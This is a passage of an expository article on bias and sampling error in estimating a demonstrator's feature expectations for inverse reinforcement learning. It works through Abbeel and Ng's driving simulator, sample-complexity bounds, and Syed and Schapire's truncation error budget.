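# Statistical bias in estimating a demonstrator's feature expectations from finite demonstrations

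## What feature expectations are and how they are estimated

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a demonstrator's goals from recordings of the demonstrator doing a task. The demonstrator is usually a person and sometimes another program. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. An engineer specifies a reward, which is a number that scores each situation, and a learning program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

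Reward functions are often hard to write down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. An engineer could give +1 for every action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, but this ignores other aspects of a decent merge, such as keeping clear of the cars in front and behind. Each omission means another round of tuning. Recordings of drivers who merge every day already contain the trade-offs between these aspects, but extracting those trade-offs is difficult.

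Many methods that learn from demonstrations summarize the recordings as a short list of numbers, called the demonstrator's feature expectations. Each number is the average total the demonstrator accumulates of one feature, such as collisions or time in the right lane, with later amounts counting for less. Researchers have to estimate these averages from a limited number of recordings of limited length, made by a demonstrator who may perform poorly. Part of the resulting error shrinks as more recordings are collected. Another part, called bias, does not shrink. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average over all the data sets that could have been collected and the true value.

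### Behaviour as a Markov decision process

Most of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the demonstrator picks an action, and the world moves randomly to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is the Markov property. The starting state of each run is drawn from a separate distribution. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and one run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken.

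A run may never end, in which case the plain sum of its rewards can be infinite. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, prevents this. A reward t steps from the start is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward at step 10 is multiplied by about 0.35 and one at step 50 by about 0.005. A task may also have a horizon H, the number of steps after which it ends. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require a γ below 1, a finite horizon, or both. The value of a policy is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects.

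### From rewards to feature expectations

A feature is a measurable property of a state. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) shows why features are useful with the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, would teach the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, but not what to do at intersections the expert never visited. A reward based on features such as speed limits and stop signs also applies to streets that are not in the recordings.

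Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed matching on such features. They write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, each between 0 and 1, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s), with weights w that nobody knows. For a policy π they define the feature expectations as

µ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ],

where the sum runs over all time steps from 0 onwards and the expectation E averages over the chance in the starting state, in the world and in the policy. The value of the policy then follows in one line, because a fixed weight can move outside both the sum and the expectation:

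value of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·µ(π).

A policy's value depends on the policy only through µ(π). For example, if a learner and a demonstrator have the same discounted time in the right lane and the same discounted number of collisions, they have equal value whether the reward favors the right lane or only penalizes collisions. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore matches its value for every w, and doesn't need to identify the true w. If the distance between µ(π) and the demonstrator's feature expectations is at most ε, and w has length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the difference in value by ε.

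Matching a demonstrator's feature expectations does not ensure good performance. Abbeel and Ng require the demonstrator only to be trying to maximize a reward, not to be optimal, so a learner that matches a poor driver drives poorly. Matching also does not identify the reward. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, w = 0 makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any demonstrations. The argument also assumes that the reward is linear in the features. If the true reward contains a part that the features cannot express, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee loosens in proportion to the maximum magnitude of that part.

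Feature expectations can also be computed by summing over state-action pairs instead of time steps. A policy's occupancy measure gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. Multiplying each entry by that pair's feature values and summing gives µ(π). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, scale the occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to 1. Numbers from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ = 0.9, even when the papers agree.

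### The Monte Carlo estimate

The usual estimator is a plain average. Take m recorded trajectories, work out the discounted feature total of each, and divide the sum by m:

µ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of recording i. Abbeel and Ng use this formula, and the survey by Arora and Doshi gives the same one.

When the recordings never stop, the estimator is unbiased. The demonstrator's true feature expectations, µ_D, are by definition the expected discounted feature total of a single trajectory. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so the average of m such totals also has expectation µ_D, whether or not the trajectories are independent. If they are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of a single total divided by m. The typical error therefore falls as one over the square root of m, so four times as many recordings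 halve it.

The proof assumes that every run starts from the task's own distribution of starting states, that the same policy produces all the runs, that nobody selects runs by their outcomes, and that the inner sum has infinitely many terms. No recording of a task without an end can meet the last condition. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng address this by truncating the trajectories after H steps. Since a feature is at most 1, the missing tail is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). Setting this bound equal to a tolerance ε and solving for H gives a sufficient length. For ε = 0.1, that is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 688 steps at γ = 0.99.

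An estimate needs enough demonstrations, and each must be long enough; exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's finite-sample theorem gives one formula for the number of demonstrations, which depends on the number of features among other things, and another for the length of each, which depends on γ.

### Three parts of the error

Let µ_W stand for the feature expectations of the behaviour that the designer actually wants. The distance between the estimate and this target splits exactly into three pieces:

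µ̂ − µ_W = (µ̂ − E[µ̂]) + (E[µ̂] − µ_D) + (µ_D − µ_W).

The first bracket is sampling noise, the error that comes from which runs happened to be recorded. The second is estimation bias, the amount by which the estimator misses the demonstrator's true feature expectations on average. The third is the demonstrator gap, the difference between what the demonstrator does and what the designer wants. The identity holds because E[µ̂] and µ_D cancel, and it is useful because the three terms have different remedies. Adding independent recordings of the same kind shrinks sampling noise towards zero but doesn't change the other two terms. Longer recordings reduce the bias that comes from cutting runs short. The demonstrator gap remains even with unlimited recordings of unlimited length, and closing it takes a better demonstrator or another source of information about what the designer wants.

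A toy example isolates the bias. Take a feature that always equals 1, with γ = 0.9. Its expectation is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 under every policy whatsoever. Now let each recording stop after ten steps although the task goes on. Each one gives (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) = 6.51. The average of five such recordings is 6.51, and so is the average of five million. Over a third of the total is missing, and the data give no hint of it, because the recordings agree with one another perfectly and their standard error is zero. At γ = 0.99 the same ten steps catch 9.56 out of 100. (If the task itself had ended after ten steps, 6.51 would be the right answer. The arithmetic cannot tell truncation, where only the recording stops, from termination, where the task does.)

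The example also shows that an estimate need not be the feature expectations of any policy, a point Abbeel and Ng make about noisy estimates. Over an unlimited run, every policy scores 10 on the constant feature, so a learner cannot find a policy that matches 6.51.

A slightly richer version of the example has all three errors. The feature now equals 1 whenever the car is in the right lane, and the designer wants it there always, so the wanted value is 10. The demonstrator chooses a lane once per trip. On 80% of trips the car stays in the right lane throughout, and on the rest it never enters it. The demonstrator's true value is therefore 8, a gap of −2. Ten-step recordings average 0.8 × 6.51 = 5.21, a bias of −2.79. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.52 with 25 recordings and 0.05 with 2,500. Collecting 100 times as many recordings makes the estimate of 5.21 more precise but does not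 reduce the difference of 4.79 between 5.21 and the value the designer wanted.

Errors can also cancel. If the designer had wanted the right lane used for only about half of the discounted time, say 5.21, the truncated estimate would have matched that target, because the recordings would have left out as much right-lane time as the demonstrator added beyond what the designer wanted. So an estimate close to the target is no evidence that either error is small, and fixing only one of them, for instance by recording for longer, can make the estimate worse.

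### How the estimate enters a maximum entropy fit

Matching feature expectations usually leaves many candidate policies and many candidate rewards. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics: among all distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's feature totals, take the one with the highest entropy, which commits itself to nothing beyond the match. In a deterministic world this distribution has a simple form. A path ζ with feature totals f(ζ) has probability

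P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely. The 2008 paper uses undiscounted totals. Gammelli and colleagues give the same construction with discounted ones, so that the average of f over the model's paths is a µ in the sense used here.

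Fitting w means choosing the weights under which the recorded paths are most probable. The logarithm of P(ζ) is w·f(ζ) − log Z(w). Averaged over the m recordings it becomes

w·µ̂ − log Z(w),

since the average of f over the recordings is precisely the Monte Carlo estimate. Differentiate with respect to w. The first term leaves µ̂. The second leaves the sum of P(ζ) f(ζ) over all paths, which is the model's own feature expectations, µ(w). The gradient is therefore

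µ̂ − µ(w).

A fitting program raises a feature's weight when the model's expectation for that feature is below the demonstrator's estimated expectation, lowers the weight when the model's expectation is above it, and stops when the two vectors of expectations match.

This formula uses only the average of the recordings, so two data sets with the same µ̂ produce the same fit, however different they look. If µ̂ = µ_D + e, the gradient is wrong by exactly e at every step, whatever the weights, and the climb ends where the model reproduces µ_D + e, provided that some setting of the weights can. The procedure neither reduces nor detects this error. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an online variant in which the learner takes one gradient step per small batch of demonstrations. Sampling noise then varies from batch to batch and partly averages out over time,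 whereas a bias pushes the weights the same way every time.

For stochastic environments, Gleave and Toyer derive the same gradient from maximum causal entropy, a later version of the method in which the model's randomness lies only in the choice of actions. They show that the likelihood of the recorded actions and the feature-matching objective have the same gradient, up to sign. They note that one step of the proof replaces the transitions in the data with the true transition probabilities, which is valid for the demonstrator's full distribution but only approximate for a finite sample.

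The proof also assumes that each trajectory runs to the horizon. If recordings are cut at ten steps, the derivation leaves an extra term, γ¹⁰ times the feature total the model predicts after the cut. For the constant feature this term is 0.349 × 10 = 3.49, and the exact gradient is 6.51 + 3.49 − 10 = 0, which is correct because a constant reward has no influence on which action is best. A program that uses the shortcut µ̂ − µ(w), with µ(w) computed for an unlimited run, drops the extra term. It gets −3.49 at every gradient step and keeps lowering the weight indefinitely. This doesn't affect behaviour when the feature is constant, but when the policy can influence the feature, omitting the term changes what the learner does.

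Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that they have estimates and not the true expectations. They put a confidence bound on each feature and combine these bounds with a result by Dudík and Schapire, which shows that allowing every feature expectation some slack around its estimate amounts to penalizing large weights, more heavily where the estimate is less certain. This is a sensible way to handle sampling noise, but it is poorly suited to bias because the slack narrows around µ̂ as data accumulate. For the constant feature, with possible totals from 0 to 10, a 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality (the bound they have in mind) still contains the true value of 10 with fifteen recordings but not with sixteen.

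The researchers collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles, then split it into roughly 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short (fewer than ten road segments), too cyclic or too noisy. A model trained on a fifth of the remaining trips predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes actually taken, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route. The filtering was reasonable and may be harmless for predicting longer trips. But if short or roundabout trips use different roads, the average over the remaining trips is a biased estimate of what these drivers do over all their trips. Collecting more weeks of data and filtering it the same way would not remove this bias. The test could not have revealed it either, because the test trips had passed the same filter.

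Recent work still uses the same average. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the conditions under which the expert demonstrates. They assume a linear reward and fit it to the empirical mean of the trajectory features. Their task has a finite horizon and their recordings cover all of it, so no trajectory is truncated. Larger batches of trajectories reduce the sampling noise, but they do not reduce the error that arises when the expert departs from the assumed model, which is proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025), which extends the method to very large populations of interacting agents, takes the expert's discounted feature expectation as known instead of estimating it, calls the assumption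 common in the field, and leaves finite-sample analysis to future work.

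## A driving style learned from two minutes of driving

Abbeel and Ng tested feature matching in a highway driving simulator. For each driving style, one of them drove for two minutes, and a program computed µ̂ from that single recording and searched for a policy to match it. The program learned all five styles they tried, including two that consisted of hitting other cars. With ordinary settings, the theorem in the same paper requires about 19,200 recordings. Much of the difference between 1 and 19,200 arises because the proof's bound is loose, but some of it arises because they tested for something easier to achieve than what the theorem guarantees.

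### The projection algorithm

The paper gives two versions of its algorithm with the same guarantees. The max-margin version solves a quadratic program in every round. The projection version replaces this with vector arithmetic and converged slightly faster in the paper's tests. It collects policies one at a time and moves a point µ̄ towards µ̂, where µ̄ is a blend of the feature expectations of the policies found so far.

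1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations, and let µ̄ start there.
2. Set the weights to w = µ̂ − µ̄. A feature of which the blend has too little gets a positive weight, and one of which it has too much gets a negative weight. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from µ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations, move µ̄ to the point on that line closest to µ̂, and return to step 2.

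Suppose there are two features, the share of time in the right lane and the share in the middle lane, with the remaining time spent in the left lane. The estimate of the driver's feature expectations is µ̂ = (0.6, 0.3). The first policy always keeps left, at (0, 0). The weights are the difference between µ̂ and this point, (0.6, 0.3). The best policy for those weights always keeps right, at (1, 0), and the point closest to µ̂ on the line between the two policies is (0.6, 0). The remaining difference, (0, 0.3), rewards only the middle lane, so the next policy stays there, at (0, 1). The point closest to µ̂ on the line from (0.6, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.47, 0.22). The distance to µ̂ has fallen from 0.67 to 0.30 to 0.15, and one more round brings it to 0.12.

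Abbeel and Ng prove that each round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor while it exceeds ε. With 15 features and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible feature total, their inequality gives an upper bound of about 11,000 rounds, but they ran 30 in the driving experiments.

The output is a list of policies, which a designer can inspect to pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. Alternatively, a final optimization finds the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to µ̂, and the learner draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and keeps to it. In the lane example, this learner stays in the right lane for 60% of its trips, the middle lane for 30% and the left lane for 10%. A driver who weaves between the lanes on every trip can have the same feature expectations. Lane shares contain no information about lane changes, so the learner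 can match them perfectly and still drive very differently from the driver it learned from.

### Five styles from 1,200 samples

The simulated car travels at 25 metres per second on a three-lane highway, faster than all the other cars. It can steer into any lane or off the road on either side. Because its speed is fixed, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five features record the car's lateral position and ten record the distance to the closest car in its lane, where a distance of zero means a collision. The simulator runs at ten steps per second, so two minutes of driving yields 1,200 samples.

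The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars there, while "right lane nasty" drives beside the road and comes back onto it to hit them. The "middle lane" driver stays in the middle and ignores all other cars. For each style, Abbeel and Ng print the demonstrator's estimated features and those of the policy they selected:

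| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | demonstrated | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | learned | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| Nasty | demonstrated | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | learned | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
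| Right lane nice | demonstrated | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 |
| | learned | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7447 | 0.2554 |
| Right lane nasty | demonstrated | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
| | learned | 0.0569 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2666 | 0.7334 |
| Middle lane | demonstrated | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
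| | learned | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

Most entries agree to within about four percentage points. The largest difference is in the nasty style, where the learned policy spends 32% of its time in the middle lane and the demonstrator spends 47%. The policy still hits cars at about the demonstrator's rate, and its driving would still look nasty to an observer. Abbeel and Ng report only that the algorithm mimicked every style "qualitatively". They did not specify a true reward for these styles, so they could not score the policies against one.

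The table compares the learned policy with µ̂. It shows how closely the algorithm matched µ̂, but not how close µ̂ was to the driver's true feature expectations. Measuring that would take more recordings of the same person driving in the same style, and the paper reports none, so the sampling noise in these estimates is unknown. If the nice driver uses the right lane 50% of the time in the long run but happened to use it 60% of the time in these two minutes, the algorithm learned to match the 60%.

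The paper also lists the weights behind each selected policy, and they mostly look sensible. The collision weight, for example, is −0.0767 for the nice style and +0.2340 for the nasty one. But in the projection algorithm the weights are the difference between µ̂ and the current blend, so they depend on the earlier policies. For the nice style, the left and middle lanes received almost equal weights (0.0077 and 0.0078), although the driver preferred the middle. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights.

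### Time averages in place of discounted totals

The demonstrated entries appear to be rounded multiples of 1/1200, a pattern the paper doesn't comment on. The nice driver's four lane figures, multiplied by 1,200, round to 159, 244, 718 and 79, which add up to exactly 1,200. The other styles follow the same pattern (the nasty driver's collisions are 140 samples), but many of the learned entries, such as 0.0904, do not. This suggests that Abbeel and Ng counted the samples in which each feature was on and divided by the length of the recording. That would make the demonstrated entries undiscounted time averages, although the theorem concerns discounted totals.

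(The counts contain one oddity. The right-lane-nice driver spent 847 samples in the right lane and 349 off the road to its right, and the right-lane-nasty driver spent 349 and 847. Both spent 4 in the middle lane. Two separate drives would hardly produce the same numbers in swapped order, and the paper offers no explanation. The learned policies' figures are not swapped copies of each other.)

The two kinds of average can differ widely. If a driver starts in the left lane, moves to the right lane after five seconds and stays there, the left lane accounts for 50 of 1,200 samples, or 4%. With γ = 0.99 and totals rescaled to add up to 1, it accounts for 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, because discounting puts most of the weight on the beginning. The time average is therefore a badly biased estimate of the discounted feature expectations here, and recording more such drives would not reduce the bias.

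Matching is still meaningful if the learner's features are also time averages. A policy that matches the demonstrator's time averages earns the same average reward per step for any reward weights, by the same argument as in the discounted case. The guarantee then concerns long-run behaviour instead of discounted value from the start, and long-run behaviour may well be what a designer cares about for highway driving.

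Time averages also make better use of the recording. At γ = 0.99, the first 230 steps carry 90% of the discounted weight, so a single discounted total would have depended almost entirely on the first 23 seconds of the drive. It would have stayed noisy even if the recording had lasted an hour. A time average becomes less noisy as the run gets longer, provided the driving doesn't get stuck in one pattern.

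Abbeel and Ng's truncation rule, in closed form, is H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99, a recording of 1,200 steps would miss at most 0.0006 of a discounted feature total that can reach 100. At γ = 0.999, the same recording could miss 301 out of 1,000. The paper gives no discount factor for the driving experiment, so the recording can't be checked against the rule. The rule is irrelevant to a time average, whose accuracy depends on whether those two minutes were typical.

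### Where 19,200 comes from

The sample bound combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, has at most a 2·exp(−2mτ²) chance of differing from its expectation by more than τ. The union bound limits the chance that at least one of several events occurs to the sum of their individual chances.

A discounted feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each of the k features, and the union bound gives a probability of at most 2k·exp(−2mτ²) that any rescaled estimate is off by more than τ.

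Abbeel and Ng split their tolerance ε in half. One half covers the distance between the learned policy and µ̂, and the other covers the distance between µ̂ and the truth. They measure distance in the ordinary Euclidean way, and the Euclidean length of a vector with k entries is at most √k times its largest entry. So it is enough for each feature to be within ε/(2√k) of its true value, which means τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Setting 2k·exp(−2mτ²) equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for m gives

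m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

For the simulator, k is 15. Let ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, which tolerates a loss of a tenth of the largest possible value, and let δ = 0.05. The first factor is 3,000, the logarithm of 600 is about 6.4, and their product is about 19,200 trajectories. At two minutes each, that is about 640 hours of driving.

As ε shrinks, the required number of trajectories grows much faster than their required length. At γ = 0.99, this tolerance corresponds to ε = 10, and the truncation rule gives a length of 230 steps. Lowering ε to 0.1 triples the length to 688 steps but multiplies the number of trajectories by ten thousand, to 192 million.

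### Why one recording was enough to copy a style

The bound gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient for every environment, demonstrator and reward within the assumptions, including demonstrators whose behaviour on one run barely helps predict the next. With fewer demonstrations, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the estimate may still be accurate.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) solves the formula for ε at a fixed m. With m = 1 and the driving settings, ε(1 − γ) is 13.9. But Abbeel and Ng assume weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so no two policies can differ by more than 1 on this scale. The theorem therefore excludes nothing for one recording, and it needs at least 192 recordings to exclude anything.

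Some of the slack comes from the √k step. Brown and Niekum point out that when the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, the worst possible reward puts all the weight on the feature with the largest error. That error therefore bounds the loss, and the √k is unnecessary. Without it, the requirement for the simulator falls from 19,200 to about 1,280, at least when µ̂ is a point that some mixture of policies can reach. More slack comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for totals that jump between zero and the maximum. A two-minute drive passes many cars, so its averages vary less than that.

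The remaining explanation is that copying a style recognizably is easier than matching its value within 10% for every possible reward. The nasty policy was still recognizable despite its 15-point error on the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng also chose each policy by inspecting the candidates, so human judgement filtered out flaws not reflected in the distance in feature space.

An experiment by Brown and Niekum suggests that this filter matters. They built a similar driving simulator, recorded one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps in which the car changed lanes at random, and ranked three policies by their largest feature discrepancy from it. A safe policy that preferred the right lane ranked last, with a discrepancy of 5.51. A policy that tried to hit cars scored 4.11, and one that changed lanes at random and ignored other cars scored 1.93. The ranking did not account for which features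 matter. The safe policy ranked last because its lane use differed from the demonstrator's, and the lane features are on far more often than the collision feature.

### How many independent samples a drive contains

The theorem can't be applied as if the experiment had 1,200 independent samples instead of one, because consecutive samples mostly repeat each other. A car in the right lane is almost certainly still there a tenth of a second later.

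Hoeffding's inequality has versions for this situation. *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018) proves one for a Markov chain, a sequence in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. The bound weakens by a factor that depends on the chain's spectral gap, 1 − λ, where λ measures how strongly the current state is correlated with recent ones. When λ = 0, the factor is 1 and the bound is the same as in the classical inequality. Other versions use the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to have little effect on the current one. *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains* (2026) reviews this work, including a 2015 result by Paulin whose constants are proportional to the mixing time.

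Suppose the driver alternates between being in the right lane and being out of it, staying about ten seconds each time. The chance of a switch is then 0.01 per step in either direction, and the correlation between samples t steps apart is λᵗ, where λ = 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98. These correlations make the variance of a long average (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = 99 times what it would be with independent samples, so the 1,200 samples give about as precise an estimate as a dozen independent ones. The estimated share of time in the right lane has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the samples were treated as independent. For a discounted total at γ = 0.99, the standard error would be 29 points, and a longer run would not reduce it.

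Real driving may mix faster or slower than this. Still, an error of 14 points is as large as the biggest discrepancy in the table, so the close agreement elsewhere between learned and demonstrated figures (for example, 0.6041 against 0.5983 in the nice driver's right lane) probably makes the estimate look more precise than it was.

In their basic form, these inequalities also assume that the chain starts in its long-run distribution. A drive that always begins in the same lane violates this assumption, so its time average is biased towards the starting conditions. This bias fades as the drive gets longer, but adding more drives of the same length doesn't reduce it.

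Recent theory often avoids the problem by assuming a different kind of data. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) studies "imitation learning from features alone". Its example is learning to drive from a video, which shows the car's movements but not the driver's actions. It assumes that the learner receives feature vectors sampled from the expert's occupancy measure, which isn't true of 1,200 consecutive frames from one drive. One way to produce such a sample is to end a run with probability 1 − γ at every step and keep only the frame on which it ended. The average of these frames is an unbiased estimate of (1 − γ)µ with no truncation, but each frame requires a new run.

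### Performance against the number of trajectories

Abbeel and Ng did vary the number of demonstrations in another experiment, on a 128-by-128 grid. The agent can try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time the action fails and it moves at random. The grid is divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block. Each block has a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, so about six do on average. The discount factor is 0.99. The demonstrator follows the optimal policy, so there is no demonstrator gap.

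Here a true reward exists, so Abbeel and Ng could plot the learner's value as a fraction of the demonstrator's, averaged over 20 grids, against the number of trajectories, from 1 to 100,000. They compared feature matching with three simpler methods. One repeats the demonstrator's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acts at random elsewhere. The other two use a single rule for each block. One of them chooses each action as frequently as the demonstrator did in that block, and the other always takes the demonstrator's most common action there.

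Feature matching approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two block-based methods beat plain repetition at first but never reached the demonstrator's level, because one rule per block is too coarse to express the optimal policy. When Abbeel and Ng told the feature-matching algorithm which blocks carried rewards, it needed even fewer trajectories. The bound changes in the same direction, since m grows with k. At ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, the formula gives about 6,600 trajectories for six features and, for 64 features, about 100,000, which is the far end of their plot.

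The result is stronger evidence than the one from the driving simulator because it measures value under a known reward. But it somewhat overstates the algorithm's performance, because the plotted value is for the best policy in the algorithm's output, and picking that policy requires knowing the reward or having a designer who can recognize good behaviour.

### An error budget that includes truncation

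Abbeel and Ng handle truncation in a footnote, outside their theorem. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, put it into the guarantee itself. Their algorithm treats the unknown reward as an opponent in a game, and its output is worth at least as much as the demonstrator's policy minus ε if

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ = (ε − 2ε_F − ε_P − 2ε_H − 2ε_R/(1 − γ))/3.

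Each subtracted term is a known source of error. ε_F is the error in computing the learner's own feature expectations, ε_P is the amount by which the reinforcement learning step falls short of optimal, and ε_R is the part of the reward that the features can't express. ε_H is the error from truncating recordings at length H, where H ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ))). This bound on H is a slightly more cautious form of Abbeel and Ng's rule, giving 691 steps instead of 688 when γ = 0.99 and ε_H = 0.1.

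The proof appears in Syed's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010). Syed warns that µ̂ "is not an unbiased estimate" because the trajectories stop at H, and therefore applies Hoeffding's inequality only to the sampling noise, the distance between µ̂ and the expected total of the first H steps. The bias, the distance between that expected total and the full expectation, is bounded by a separate term, ε_H, which does not depend on m. The proof then adds the two bounds.

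The noise term and ε_H each enter the final guarantee twice. The algorithm searches for a policy that does well relative to µ̂ instead of the true µ_D, which adds an error of up to one noise term plus one ε_H. Converting the result back into a statement about µ_D can add the same error again, which explains the 2ε_H. The division by three comes from the two noise terms and an equal allowance for stopping the algorithm after finitely many rounds.

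Syed and Schapire's bound doesn't have the factor k in front, because they require only that the largest error in any one feature be small. It instead has a factor of nine, from squaring the three. With all the subtracted errors at zero, the requirement is 18/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), compared with 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ) for Abbeel and Ng. This lowers the number of recordings from about 19,200 to about 11,500 for the 15 driving features, and from 100,000 to 14,000 for the 64 features of the grid. With fewer than nine features, Syed and Schapire's formula requires more recordings than Abbeel and Ng's.

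Syed and Schapire's formula also assumes that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. A designer who doesn't know must add a copy of each feature with its sign reversed, which raises the driving figure to about 12,800. They believe that their lower sample requirement also holds for the projection algorithm, and cite a personal communication from Abbeel.

Two later comparisons show how far such numbers are from practice, though both need correcting. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list 1,624,056 demonstrations for Abbeel and Ng's bound and 3,654,126 for Syed and Schapire's, at a regret threshold of 0.1 in small gridworlds. The formulas give exactly these figures for four features, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. But the formulas measure ε in raw units of reward, while the regret threshold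 is a fraction of the gap between an optimal policy and a random one. If that gap were 5, the same threshold would correspond to ε = 0.5, and the first figure would drop to about 65,000.

Brown and Niekum report that Syed and Schapire's bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to match what their own Bayesian method establishes from one, though the formula they print gives about 11,800. With one demonstration, they report that Syed and Schapire's bound on the loss in value is 142.59, while the formula gives about 102. No loss in their gridworld can exceed 10. By either calculation, the bound is useless for the number of demonstrations people collect in practice.

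The Bayesian method needs so few demonstrations because it assumes that the demonstrator's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. It also uses each recorded action as evidence about the reward instead of reducing the recording to feature totals. When Brown and Niekum made 20% of the demonstrator's actions random and set the method's confidence in the demonstrator too high, its bounds often fell below the true loss.

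Loose as it is, Syed and Schapire's budget puts a price on short recordings. The following figures use their formulas with 15 features, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, and set every error except noise and truncation to zero:

| Steps per recording | Truncation error ε_H | Recordings required |
|---|---|---|
| 691 | 0.1 | 12,000 |
| 461 | 1 | 18,000 |
| 392 | 2 | 32,000 |
| 322 | 4 | 288,000 |
| 300 | 5 | no number suffices |

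When each recording is at least about 460 steps long, a moderate number of extra recordings can make up for the missing steps. The extra recordings reduce the noise, which leaves more of the tolerance for the bias, but they don't reduce the bias itself. At 300 steps, the two truncation terms use up the whole tolerance, so ε′ is zero and no number of demonstrations is enough for the guarantee to hold.

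## Ten short walks through a gridworld

For the driving features at γ = 0.99, no number of 300-step recordings was enough for Syed and Schapire's guarantee. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (Boularias and Chaib-Draa, 2010) used ten 50-step recordings. With these recordings, two established algorithms that compare feature expectations collected little or no reward, but a simple classifier did about as well as the demonstrator.

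The recordings come from grids of 16×16 and 24×24 cells. The agent moves in four directions, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Non-overlapping regions cover the grid, and each region has its own reward and its own feature, which equals 1 while the agent is in that region. The demonstrator follows the optimal policy, so there is no demonstrator gap, and any error comes from the estimate or from how the algorithms use it.

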